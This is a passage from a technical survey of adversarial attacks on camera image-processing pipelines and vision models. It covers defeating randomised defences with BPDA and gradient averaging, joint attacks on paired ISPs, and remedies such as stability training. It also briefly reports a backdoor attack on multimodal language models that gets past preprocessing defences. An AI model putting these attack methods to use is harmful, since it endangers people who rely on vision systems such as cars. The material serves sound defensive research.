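PGD needs a gradient, which S doesn't provide. An attacker who ignores the defence, or can't differentiate it, computes a perturbation for the wrong system. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns against concluding that a defence works because such an attack fails.

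Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) gets around the missing gradient. The attacker runs the real defence to produce the picture, but computes the gradient using the derivative of a simpler function. For example, a stage that rounds each value to a whole number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no useful gradient. Because the rounded output stays close to the input, the attacker can assume a slope of 1 instead. The textbook describes how this method defeats JPEG compression.

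Zhang and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who had full access to the preprocessing but only the gradients of its differentiable parts. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy fell to 1.83% with G alone but stayed at 63.97% with G and S together. They present this as evidence for the benefit of S, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 14.28% with the same defence. Most of the protection in the first test therefore came from the attacker's lack of a usable derivative for S.

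That obstacle is small for a determined attacker. S should be easier to imitate with a proxy than Phan and colleagues' chips were, because it consists mostly of standard functions from public software libraries.

### Adding randomness

The randomised version repeats the whole conversion a random number of times, up to 20, and adds fresh noise to the picture and to the RAW image each time. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, which is about 13 levels on the 0–255 scale, or three times the largest perturbation in the table. As printed, the algorithm can draw zero repetitions, which would send roughly one picture in 20 to the classifier unprocessed.

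Zhang and colleagues argue that this randomness prevents an attacker from building an accurate proxy. Accuracy under BPDA rose to 38.85%, compared with 6.39% for the best competing defence. With a second classifier, InceptionV3, the figures were 36.43% and 4.58%.

An attacker can average over the randomness instead of predicting each outcome. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) runs the defence many times, computes a gradient each time and averages the results. This helps PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, because averaging makes the sign more reliable. Suppose the average gradient at a pixel is 1 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the wrong sign 42% of the time, compared with about 2% for the average of 100 gradients.

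Zhang and colleagues don't describe such averaging, so their test was probably too weak for a randomised defence. The 38.85% is best read as an upper limit on accuracy against a well-prepared attacker. No one appears to have published an independent test of the defence with a stronger attack.

Tests of similar defences suggest the true figure could be much lower. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence paper unrelated to the robot patch attack of the same name, tested JPEG compression and BaRT, which applies a random series of transformations. Attacks that used BPDA and averaging reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers to nearly zero at a perturbation bound of 4/255.

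*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same weakness in defences against images perturbed to trigger a backdoor. When the attacker accounted for the defence when computing the perturbation, the attack succeeded 82.5% to 93.0% of the time against JPEG compression and 97.0% to 98.0% against blurring. A planted backdoor probably makes the attack easier than it would be on an ordinary model, so these rates may not apply to cameras.

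Other results are more favourable to the defender. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which used 94 types of patch and 94,000 images, found that attacks that took the defence into account bypassed many defences, but that defences with complex or random components remained relatively effective. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues designed attacks specifically for several defences that compress and reconstruct the picture. The attacks were still much harder when the reconstructions looked realistic.

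Realism might also help the RAW-based defence, since G learns to produce natural-looking photographs. But whatever realism G achieved wasn't enough by itself, because G alone failed once the attacker had its gradient.

### Comparing the answers from two ISPs

A system could instead process each RAW image with two different ISPs, classify both pictures and raise an alarm if the labels differ. The Mali-C71 already produces two differently processed outputs from one stream of readings, so some cars might need little extra camera hardware, although the classifier would have to run twice.

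Phan and colleagues' results with four ISPs allow a rough estimate of how well this would work. For example, an attack on the Myriad 2 that was designed not to affect the others succeeded on 92.2% of images, while the classifier behind the Mali-C71 mislabelled 4.3%. Even if all of those errors occurred on images where the attack succeeded, the two labels would differ for at least 87.9% of images, or 95% of the successful attacks. The table applies the same calculation to other pairs.

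| ISP under attack | ISP used for comparison | Successful camera-specific attacks exposed | Successful single-camera attacks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | At least 95% | At least 70% |
| Mali-C71 | Myriad 2 | At least 95% | At least 64% |
| Bilateral Filter ISP | Demosaicing ISP | 100% | At least 3% |
| Demosaicing ISP | Bilateral Filter ISP | 100% | At least 59% |

The true rates could be higher, because two wrong labels can also differ. This comparison works best against camera-specific attacks because they leave the second ISP's label correct. Against single-camera attacks, the choice of ISPs matters more. If the attack targets the Bilateral Filter ISP, the Demosaicing ISP could produce the same wrong label, and the system would raise no alarm.

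False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose the two labels differ on 5% of ordinary pictures and an attacker has altered one picture in 10,000. Among 10,000 pictures, the system would raise about 500 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. Phan and colleagues don't report how often their ISPs led to different labels without an attack. Requiring the labels to differ over several frames would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real attack.

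### Attacking both ISPs at once

An attacker who knows about the comparison has no reason to spare the second ISP. With the same target class t for both, the problem becomes:

minimise L(f₁(x + δ), t) + L(f₂(x + δ), t)

An attack that fools both ISPs needs the same proxies as a camera-specific attack, but both terms now favour the same label. In the earlier two-pixel example, the perturbation (1, 1)/√2 raises the score by 2.83 behind both ISPs. No perturbation of that length can raise it by more than 3.16 behind ISP A, so fooling both reduces the effect on A by only about a tenth, while sparing B reduces it by more than half.

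More generally, suppose two systems' sensitive directions are equally long and meet at an angle θ. A perturbation halfway between them has cos(θ/2) of the full effect on each system, which is still 71% at 90 degrees. With four systems whose directions are all perpendicular, a perturbation equally aligned with all of them has 50% of the full effect on each, so doubling its strength would make up for the loss. These figures rely on the linear approximation, and real ISPs could make a joint attack harder.

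Nobody appears to have tried a joint attack on a system that compares two hardware ISPs. However, *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* fooled all four of its digit classifiers at once on every test image, and the camera-agnostic patch by Wei and colleagues hid people from a detector on six different devices. Comparing ISPs is therefore useful against attackers who don't know about the second ISP or can't access it. A defender who relies on the comparison should keep the second ISP's design and settings secret and change them occasionally.

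### Comparing models, cameras and moments

The same idea works with two models that receive the same picture. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object. In a road test, a car with a front camera approached a printed stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign's pattern fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still detected the sign, and the car's software logged the mismatch as an attack.

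The researchers had computed that pattern only for the object detector, so the road test covers the easier case. They also studied joint attacks, in which the attacker tries to defeat both the detector and the consistency check.

Self-driving cars can also compare images from overlapping cameras. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a network on images from left, central and right cameras at two successive moments to recognise mismatches between the views and sudden changes over time. The network should therefore detect a perturbation that affects only one camera or flickers from frame to frame.

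A print in the scene is harder to catch this way because every camera can see it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) considers an attacker who knows the detector completely and computes one patch to print for three front cameras. Kühr and colleagues cite it as evidence that physical attacks can work against several cameras at once.

Extra cameras add little protection against a camera-specific attack if they are all the same model, because they would process the pattern similarly and could all make the same error. Cameras with different ISPs would be more likely to disagree, although differences in their position would also cause some harmless mismatches.

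### Changing the camera's settings at random

A camera could vary its ISP settings from picture to picture so that an attacker never knows which pipeline to target. Random white balance would do little against PGD. Varying the denoising, demosaicing or compression would disturb a perturbation more, but the model would have to stay accurate under every variation.

If a camera chooses randomly between two ISPs for each picture, a perturbation that works on only one succeeds half the time, while a joint attack can succeed every time. The attacker's obvious response is to average gradients over the possible settings. Wei and colleagues go further with an adversarial game between patch and ISP, which searches for the settings least favourable to the patch. Both methods weaken the attack, so random settings probably help most against perturbations that are already faint.

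Kühr and colleagues list randomised readout as a defence against rolling-shutter attacks. A sensor that reads its rows in random order would scatter the effect of a flickering light across the picture instead of producing a few broad stripes. An attacker who doesn't know the order can't choose the pattern, though the light would still degrade the picture.

### Building a more robust camera

Phan and colleagues suggest designing the optics, ISP and model together to resist attacks, but they didn't test such a design. A designer could, for example, choose a lens and filter that remove fine patterns that the classifier is unusually sensitive to. This would limit faint perturbations, but it would also remove detail that the model may need to recognise distant objects.

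Some newer ISPs may make attacks easier. *Adversarial RAW* describes two neural networks, DeepISP and CameraNet, that can take over much of an ISP's work. Anyone with such a network's weights can compute its gradients exactly, so they don't need a proxy.

*Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021) puts a light-based processor inside the classifier. The processor mixes the values from an earlier layer at random and reduces each result to one of two values. The researchers found that BPDA was ineffective because the attacker doesn't know how the processor mixes the values. The defence also withstood several attacks that use only the model's outputs. But against perturbations computed on other models, the training method alone provided the robustness, without the processor.

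That processor sits behind the camera, so the experiment doesn't show that optics in front of a sensor could have the same effect. The defence also relies on keeping the hardware's parameters secret. An attacker might get around that secrecy with a proxy, although a random optical mixture may be much harder to imitate than an ISP.

Better sensors can help against cruder attacks. Kühr and colleagues aimed a commercial laser rangefinder at a camera from just below a stop sign ten metres away. The laser made the detector completely miss the sign, which it had previously detected with 99.96% confidence. Switching on HDR imaging brought its confidence back to 98.95%, but the detector still mistook a building for a train whenever the laser was on.

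The test covers a single scene, and Domeke and colleagues later attacked HDR itself, using pulsed light to distort the HDR pictures from several cameras, including one from the same Raspberry Pi series. Kühr and colleagues had warned that changes meant to make a camera more robust could also give attackers something new to exploit.

### How a car-security standard rates the attacks

Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed, 14 concern the physical scene, 15 the sensor, five the ISP and eight the software that uses the picture. Only Zhang and colleagues' paper, one of the five on the ISP, is purely about defence. Research on image quality and everyday reliability deals with ISPs much more often but rarely covers deliberate attacks.

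To compare the attacks, Kühr and colleagues used ISO 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. The standard combines an attack's impact with its feasibility to give a risk from 1 to 5, but leaves the exact formula to the user. Kühr and colleagues rated impact by the possible injuries, the loss of vehicle functions and whether the attacker can control the result. For feasibility, they added up points for the difficulties an attacker faces:

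| Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | None 0, partial 5, full 11 |
| Distance to the camera | Under 100 m 0, under 10 m 1, under 1 m 4, under 10 cm 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. All four ISP attacks in the survey were rated as having major impact, medium feasibility and a risk of 3.

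For the camera-specific attack, that rating assumes the attacker knows nothing about the system, but Phan and colleagues used the classifier's weights. Treating this as full knowledge would add 11 points, lowering the feasibility to very low and the risk from 3 to 1. Treating it as partial knowledge, because the ISPs were closed, would add 5 points and put the attack near the border between medium and low feasibility.

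The points for distance are based on where the researchers placed their equipment in the original experiments, which may not be the greatest distance at which an attack could work. Kühr and colleagues also left out the time needed to develop an attack, which the standard normally includes. This makes camera-specific attacks look easier, since they take a long time to prepare.

Kühr and colleagues suggest the RAW-based defence against several classes of attack, including the one that contains camera-specific attacks, but Zhang and colleagues never tested it on camera-specific attacks. It would probably stop many attacks by people unaware of it, because they would face an unfamiliar pipeline, but an attacker who knew about it could train a proxy for the camera and the defence together.

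## Errors that camera differences cause without an attacker

A model can label the same scene differently depending on the camera, even when nobody has tampered with the scene or the image. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how often this happens with phones. They call a result unstable if the same model labels a scene correctly on at least one device and clearly incorrectly on at least one other. They exclude scenes that the model mislabels on every device, because it is hard to say which wrong label is worse.

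Ordinary differences between cameras cause errors mainly on pictures that already lie close to the model's boundary between two labels, because these differences, unlike an attack, aren't designed to change a picture in the direction to which the model is most sensitive.

### Five phones in front of one screen

Cidon and colleagues mounted a Samsung Galaxy S10, an iPhone XR and three other phones in front of a screen in a darkened room. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and the phones took 68,125 photographs from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 classifier, with fixed weights, labelled all the photographs.

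The classifier's accuracy was similar on every phone, between 59% and 64%. Yet for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it labeled at least one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly. Labels could differ even on a single phone, as when an untouched Galaxy S10 took two photographs a second apart and the classifier labeled one "bubble" and the other "water bottle". But disagreement within one phone model was much rarer than disagreement between phone models.

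Average accuracy can hide this because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two phones photograph the same 1,000 scenes:

| | Phone B right | Phone B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Phone A right | 540 | 80 |
| Phone A wrong | 80 | 300 |

Both phones are right on 620 of the 1,000 scenes, so both have 62% accuracy. But each is right on 80 scenes that the other gets wrong, so 160 scenes (16%) are unstable. The gap in accuracy depends only on the difference between those two counts, so it can be zero however large they are. Adding a third phone can make more scenes unstable but can't make any unstable scene stable, so instability rates from tests with different numbers of devices aren't directly comparable.

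### ISP, compression or sensor?

To find the causes, Cidon and colleagues changed one part of the process at a time:

| What changed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.66% |
| Software that converts the RAW image (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 54.75% and 49.96% | 14.11% |
| Phone's processor and operating system, with identical files | – | 0.64% |

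These figures come from separate tests, so they are not shares of one total. The 14.11% for ISPs comes from two computer programs, ImageMagick and Photoshop, which stood in for phone ISPs because Cidon and colleagues couldn't access those in full. The two programs may differ more than two phones do. The classifier was also less accurate with Photoshop. It labeled about 9.5% of the pictures correctly only when ImageMagick processed them, and about 4.7% only when Photoshop did.

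The small effect in the last row came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files. With PNG files, all five phones in that test gave the same answers.

In another test, Cidon and colleagues converted RAW images from the iPhone and the Samsung with the same software. If ISPs and compression caused most of the instability, this should have removed most of it, but instability fell by only 11.5%. Some phones may process the data before releasing it as RAW, so the test doesn't rule out ISPs as a major cause. Still, lenses, sensors and random noise probably matter more than the 14% figure suggests.

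Unstable pictures usually had low confidence scores, whether the label was right or wrong, so a system could flag many of them as doubtful. For some pictures, however, the classifier's confidence score was very high on one phone and low on another.

### Wrong white balance

White balance barely disrupts a PGD attack, but if the camera estimates the colour of the light incorrectly, the resulting tint can cause a model to make errors without an attack. People tend to discard tinted photographs, so the web collections that supply training data contain few of them.

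In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated five white-balance settings and two photographic styles on ImageNet's validation images. Six classifiers of the time lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of accuracy. Two models that label every pixel lost about 2.5 points.

The simulation altered finished pictures, so Afifi and Brown also processed 518 RAW images with Adobe's conversion software, which closely imitates a camera's ISP. One classifier, AlexNet, scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with a range of fixed settings. They had removed the pictures in which automatic white balance visibly failed, so the comparison shows how much a wrong setting lowers the score but not how often cameras choose one. The average loss in everyday use should be smaller.

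### Searching for the worst settings

Testing a few typical settings can miss the ones that do the most harm. A worst-case test would solve

max over Θ: L( g(h(x, Θ)), y )

where Θ stands for the ISP's settings, h for the ISP, g for the model and y for the correct answer. Nobody changes a pixel directly. The differentiable proxies that Tseng and colleagues built to find good camera settings could just as well find bad ones, if the search followed the gradient the other way. Cui, Yang and Harada (2025), in *RAW-Adapter*, mention a learned ISP called Neural Photo-Finishing that supports "adversarial photo editing", but there seems to be no dedicated study of worst-case ISP settings for current models.

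*RawVLA* comes closest. It varies five properties of the processing, one at a time, for models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements:

- Exposure mattered most. The robots succeeded only within a limited range around the default and failed almost completely when the picture was much too dark or too bright.
- Mild noise was harmless, but success fell quickly from moderate noise onwards.
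- Very flat or very strong contrast caused abrupt failures.
- Colour shifts had little effect on some models. Others, which also predict what the scene will look like next, did better with warm colours than with cool ones.
- Coarser rounding did little damage until only two bits were left, or four levels per colour.

Testing one property at a time can miss harmful combinations. Five properties with ten values each require 50 such tests but have 100,000 possible combinations, and *RawVLA* doesn't search these combinations for the worst case.

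There may also be no single ISP setting that is safe for every picture. *AdaptiveISP* (2024) chooses a pipeline for each picture and finds that different groups of pictures need different ones. On LOD, a collection of low-light photographs, this raised the average precision of the detector YOLO-v3 from 55.6 to 71.4. Another detector, DDQ, which was not used to train the method, improved from 50.3 to 74.0. A fixed ISP can evidently make a detector much less accurate in low light, even when the camera has no fault.

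### Benchmarks that vary the sensor's settings

Some researchers photograph the same objects under many camera settings instead of simulating the effects of those settings. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) describes an early experiment that used five objects, seven levels of light, eight shutter speeds and eight levels of gain, for a total of 2,240 pictures. The performance of four detection methods depended strongly on both the light and the settings, and settings that worked well under one light level didn't reliably work well under another.

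*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) extended the idea to 200 object classes. Its benchmark, ImageNet-ES, consists of photographs of pictures shown on a monitor, taken with the room light on or off. For each of 1,000 test pictures, the camera took five shots with automatic exposure and 27 with manual settings, one for each combination of three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures.

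A monitor emits its own light, so room lighting affects its picture less than it affects a real object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, a dataset of 192,000 photographs. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the photographs show printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

Brightness differs by a factor of more than 160,000 between the extremes of the manual settings. The slowest shutter speed lets in 250 times as much light as the fastest, the widest aperture lets in about ten times as much as the narrowest, and the highest sensitivity amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. Many of the photographs must be almost black or almost white, so an average over all of them is of little use for comparing two cameras that both expose a scene sensibly. The benchmark is better suited to testing methods that choose the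 settings for each scene, which both 2025 papers propose.

### Current detectors and vision-language models

Some changes in processing do only limited harm. In a test of driving detectors, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) found that simulated dead pixels lowered average precision from 88% to 84% at worst. Leaving out noise reduction or sharpening degraded the results gradually as the fault got worse. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports that moderate degradation of barely processed images need not reduce detectors' performance much. In its tests, the area of ground each pixel covered had the clearest effect.

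Models that combine images and language may also be less prone to these errors. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, presumably because their huge training sets already contain such images.

But these are averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, gave four models physics questions with pictures, then repeated the questions with the exposure slightly changed:

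| Model | Accuracy on original pictures | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Jung and colleagues appear to have counted a question as changed if any of 15 altered pictures changed the answer. That amounts to a small random search for a harmful setting, so the last column overstates the risk from a single photograph. A single altered picture may have changed the answer as little as 0.6% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. The commercial models may also give different answers to an identical picture. Each exposure change, of about half a photographic stop, makes the picture at least 37% brighter or 27% darker, which is easy to see side by side.

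The two open models, Qwen and Gemma, reacted about as strongly to changes of white balance and to repeated JPEG compression. On the pictures that changed their answers, both models were right only about 30% of the time, so many of the changed answers were mistakes. The same questions tended to affect several models. Qwen changed its answer on 31 of the 41 questions where GPT-5.5 did, which suggests that some pictures are hard for any model to read reliably. Newer models may do better, because the more accurate models in this comparison changed their answers less often.

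Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for such sensitivity in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. An encoder is the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a list of numbers that ideally describes what the picture shows. The researchers tested 47 encoders and found that these numbers also contain information about how a camera or program processed the picture. Encoders trained on pictures with captions, such as CLIP, retained the most of this information. A simple classifier using only the numbers could often identify which of six JPEG compression levels a picture had, with more than 80% accuracy for the encoders where it did best.

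Camera traces were weaker but still present. With 95% of each picture covered to hide its content, the caption-trained encoders identified the manufacturer 20% to just over 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether encoders could match each picture to its counterpart from the other type of camera. One encoder was almost perfect when all the wrong candidates also came from the other type, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the picture being matched. The shared camera type made the encoder's representations of different things too similar.

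A model can also score well by relying on camera traces instead of the object itself. If most training pictures of one object come from smartphones, the model may learn to recognise the object partly by the traces smartphones leave. Its accuracy will then look good until people photograph the object with another kind of camera.

### Training on varied pictures

The simplest remedy is to show the model the same scene with different processing during training. Cidon and colleagues adapted a method called stability training, which minimises

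L = L₀(x) + α · L_s(x, x′)

Here x is a training picture, x′ is another version of it, and L₀ is the usual classification loss. L_s penalises the model for treating the two versions differently, and α sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty can compare either the model's internal features or its final probabilities. They trained on Samsung photographs and then measured instability between the Samsung and the iPhone:

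| Second version of each picture | Penalty on features | Penalty on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary extra training) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Random noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| Random changes to colour, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| The matching iPhone photograph | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The random changes in the third row are the most practical option, because they require no photographs from the second phone. Matching photographs gave the best single result, but only with the penalty on features. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 332 pictures. If that is its size, only 11 pictures separate 7.22% from 3.91%, and the best three results are spaced one picture apart.

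Cidon and colleagues say their method reduces instability by 75%, presumably relative to the 14–17% from the first experiment, which used five phones and an untuned model. The best version reduced instability by 46% compared with ordinary extra training on the same pictures.

Afifi and Brown trained classifiers on images with realistic white-balance errors. On the pictures made from RAW images, this raised AlexNet's accuracy from 73.4% to 78.8% under varied settings, and slightly under automatic white balance. In a harder test with 100 classes and simulated errors, accuracy on tinted pictures rose from 52.6% to 67.0%, but accuracy on normal pictures fell from 76.8% to 73.5%. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the camera gets the colour wrong.

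Altering pictures during training may also explain why some encoders retain fewer camera traces. The encoders least affected in Ramos and colleagues' tests had learned from heavily altered, unlabeled pictures. A caption-based model also retained less information about processing when the team trained it with such alterations.

Jung and colleagues instead correct a trained model as it writes its answer. When the model is unsure of the next word, their method weakens the internal activity patterns associated with changed answers. For Qwen and altered exposure, this restored 64.5% of the changed answers but disturbed 12.1% of those that had stayed the same. At these rates, the method brings the answers closer to the originals overall only if the altered exposure had changed more than about 16% of them. The method also needs access to the model's internals and separate preparation for each kind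 of change.

### Models that take RAW images

Another approach is to bypass the camera's ISP and let the model's developer control the processing. However, RAW training data is scarce. The usual collections contain a few thousand images, while existing models were trained on millions of finished pictures. Cui and colleagues therefore keep a model trained on finished pictures and add two sets of small networks. One set converts the RAW image by setting the gain, denoising, white balance and colours, and the other passes information from those steps into the model's inner layers. The additions have 0.2 to 0.8 million adjustable values, compared with 25.6 million in ResNet-50, a common vision network.

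On the low-light LOD photographs, one detector's average precision rose from 58.4 with the camera's own ISP to 62.1. Randomly varying brightness, colour, noise and blur in training raised it to 62.8. Cui and colleagues also trained detectors on ordinary RAW pictures and tested them on conditions absent from the training pictures. The table gives average precision, and "varied" means training included the random changes.

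| Condition | Plain RAW | Plain RAW, varied | RAW-Adapter | RAW-Adapter, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7 | 87.1 | 88.7 | 88.9 |
| Low light | 74.9 | 81.2 | 75.9 | 84.9 |
| Overexposure | 80.5 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 78.9 |
| Out of focus | 38.0 | 63.4 | 32.3 | 64.8 |
| Moiré | 80.1 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Simulated iPhone X sensor | 87.2 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Simulated Samsung sensor | 87.5 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 88.8 |

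Without varied training, RAW-Adapter did far worse than plain RAW input on overexposed pictures. It had learned to adjust ordinary pictures, and those adjustments probably made overexposed ones worse. Most of the improvement in difficult conditions came from the varied training, which also helped the model that used plain RAW input.

Changing the sensor hardly affected this detector, but it had a larger effect on a model that labels every pixel. When the data imitated a Samsung sensor, that model's score fell from 57.6 to 48.8 with plain RAW input, but only from 57.6 to 56.2 with RAW-Adapter. RAW input removes differences between ISPs but not between sensors. However, these tests used software to translate one sensor's data into another's, and the benchmark leaves out ISP faults such as wrong white balance.

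### An ISP trained for a robot

*RawVLA* adjusts the ISP to suit a robot's control model and leaves the control model unchanged. During training, the ISP learns to set exposure, white balance, colour and contrast from the error in the robot's predicted movements. It also uses its previous settings, so the picture's appearance doesn't change abruptly between frames.

In a test with real robot arms, success in low light rose from 0% with the default ISP to 66.5%. In normal light, the success rate was 75.0%, compared with 76.5% for the default, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the default ISP used constant settings. An ordinary camera would have brightened the dark pictures automatically, and the arms would probably have succeeded some of the time.

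The effect was more moderate in simulation. Averaged over five light levels, the success rate rose from 43.0% to 68.8% on one set of tasks and from 43.9% to 55.0% on another. The second result is a 25% relative improvement over the default ISP. The paper's figure of 86% is relative to the best competing neural ISP, which did worse than the default.

The new ISP processes 168 frames per second, which is slower than the four alternatives but faster than the robots' cameras supply frames. Its larger drawbacks are that the camera must output RAW data and developers must train a separate ISP for each control model. The main tests varied the light but not the camera, so they don't show whether an ISP trained for one sensor would work with another.

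### What a test result covers

A model's measured accuracy or robustness depends partly on the camera pipeline that produced the test images. If a manufacturer tests a detector with one camera and sells it with another, the measured figure is only an estimate for the product. The pipeline may differ even between units of the same product, since Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones of the same model can contain different ISPs.

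A firmware update can change a camera's denoising, sharpening, colour or compression without changing the vision model's weights. No published study appears to have measured a model's errors before and after such an update, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Developers could measure the effect of a firmware update by storing a set of RAW images, processing them with the old and new firmware, and counting how many of the model's answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Suppose accuracy on 2,000 pictures rises from 90% to 90.5%. The update could have corrected 10 errors and introduced none, or corrected 70 and introduced 60. In a car's vision system, all 60 new errors might involve pedestrians at night.

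Tests on stored RAW images can't detect changes in how the camera chooses exposure and gain, because it sets both before it records an image. A full test also needs new photographs of the same scenes, with several shots for each version so that random noise isn't mistaken for an effect of the update.

Security testers also have to compute new attacks after a firmware update. A perturbation computed for the old firmware may stop working, just as most single-camera attacks failed when Phan and colleagues changed the ISP, but that doesn't make the updated camera more secure, because an attacker can train a new proxy.
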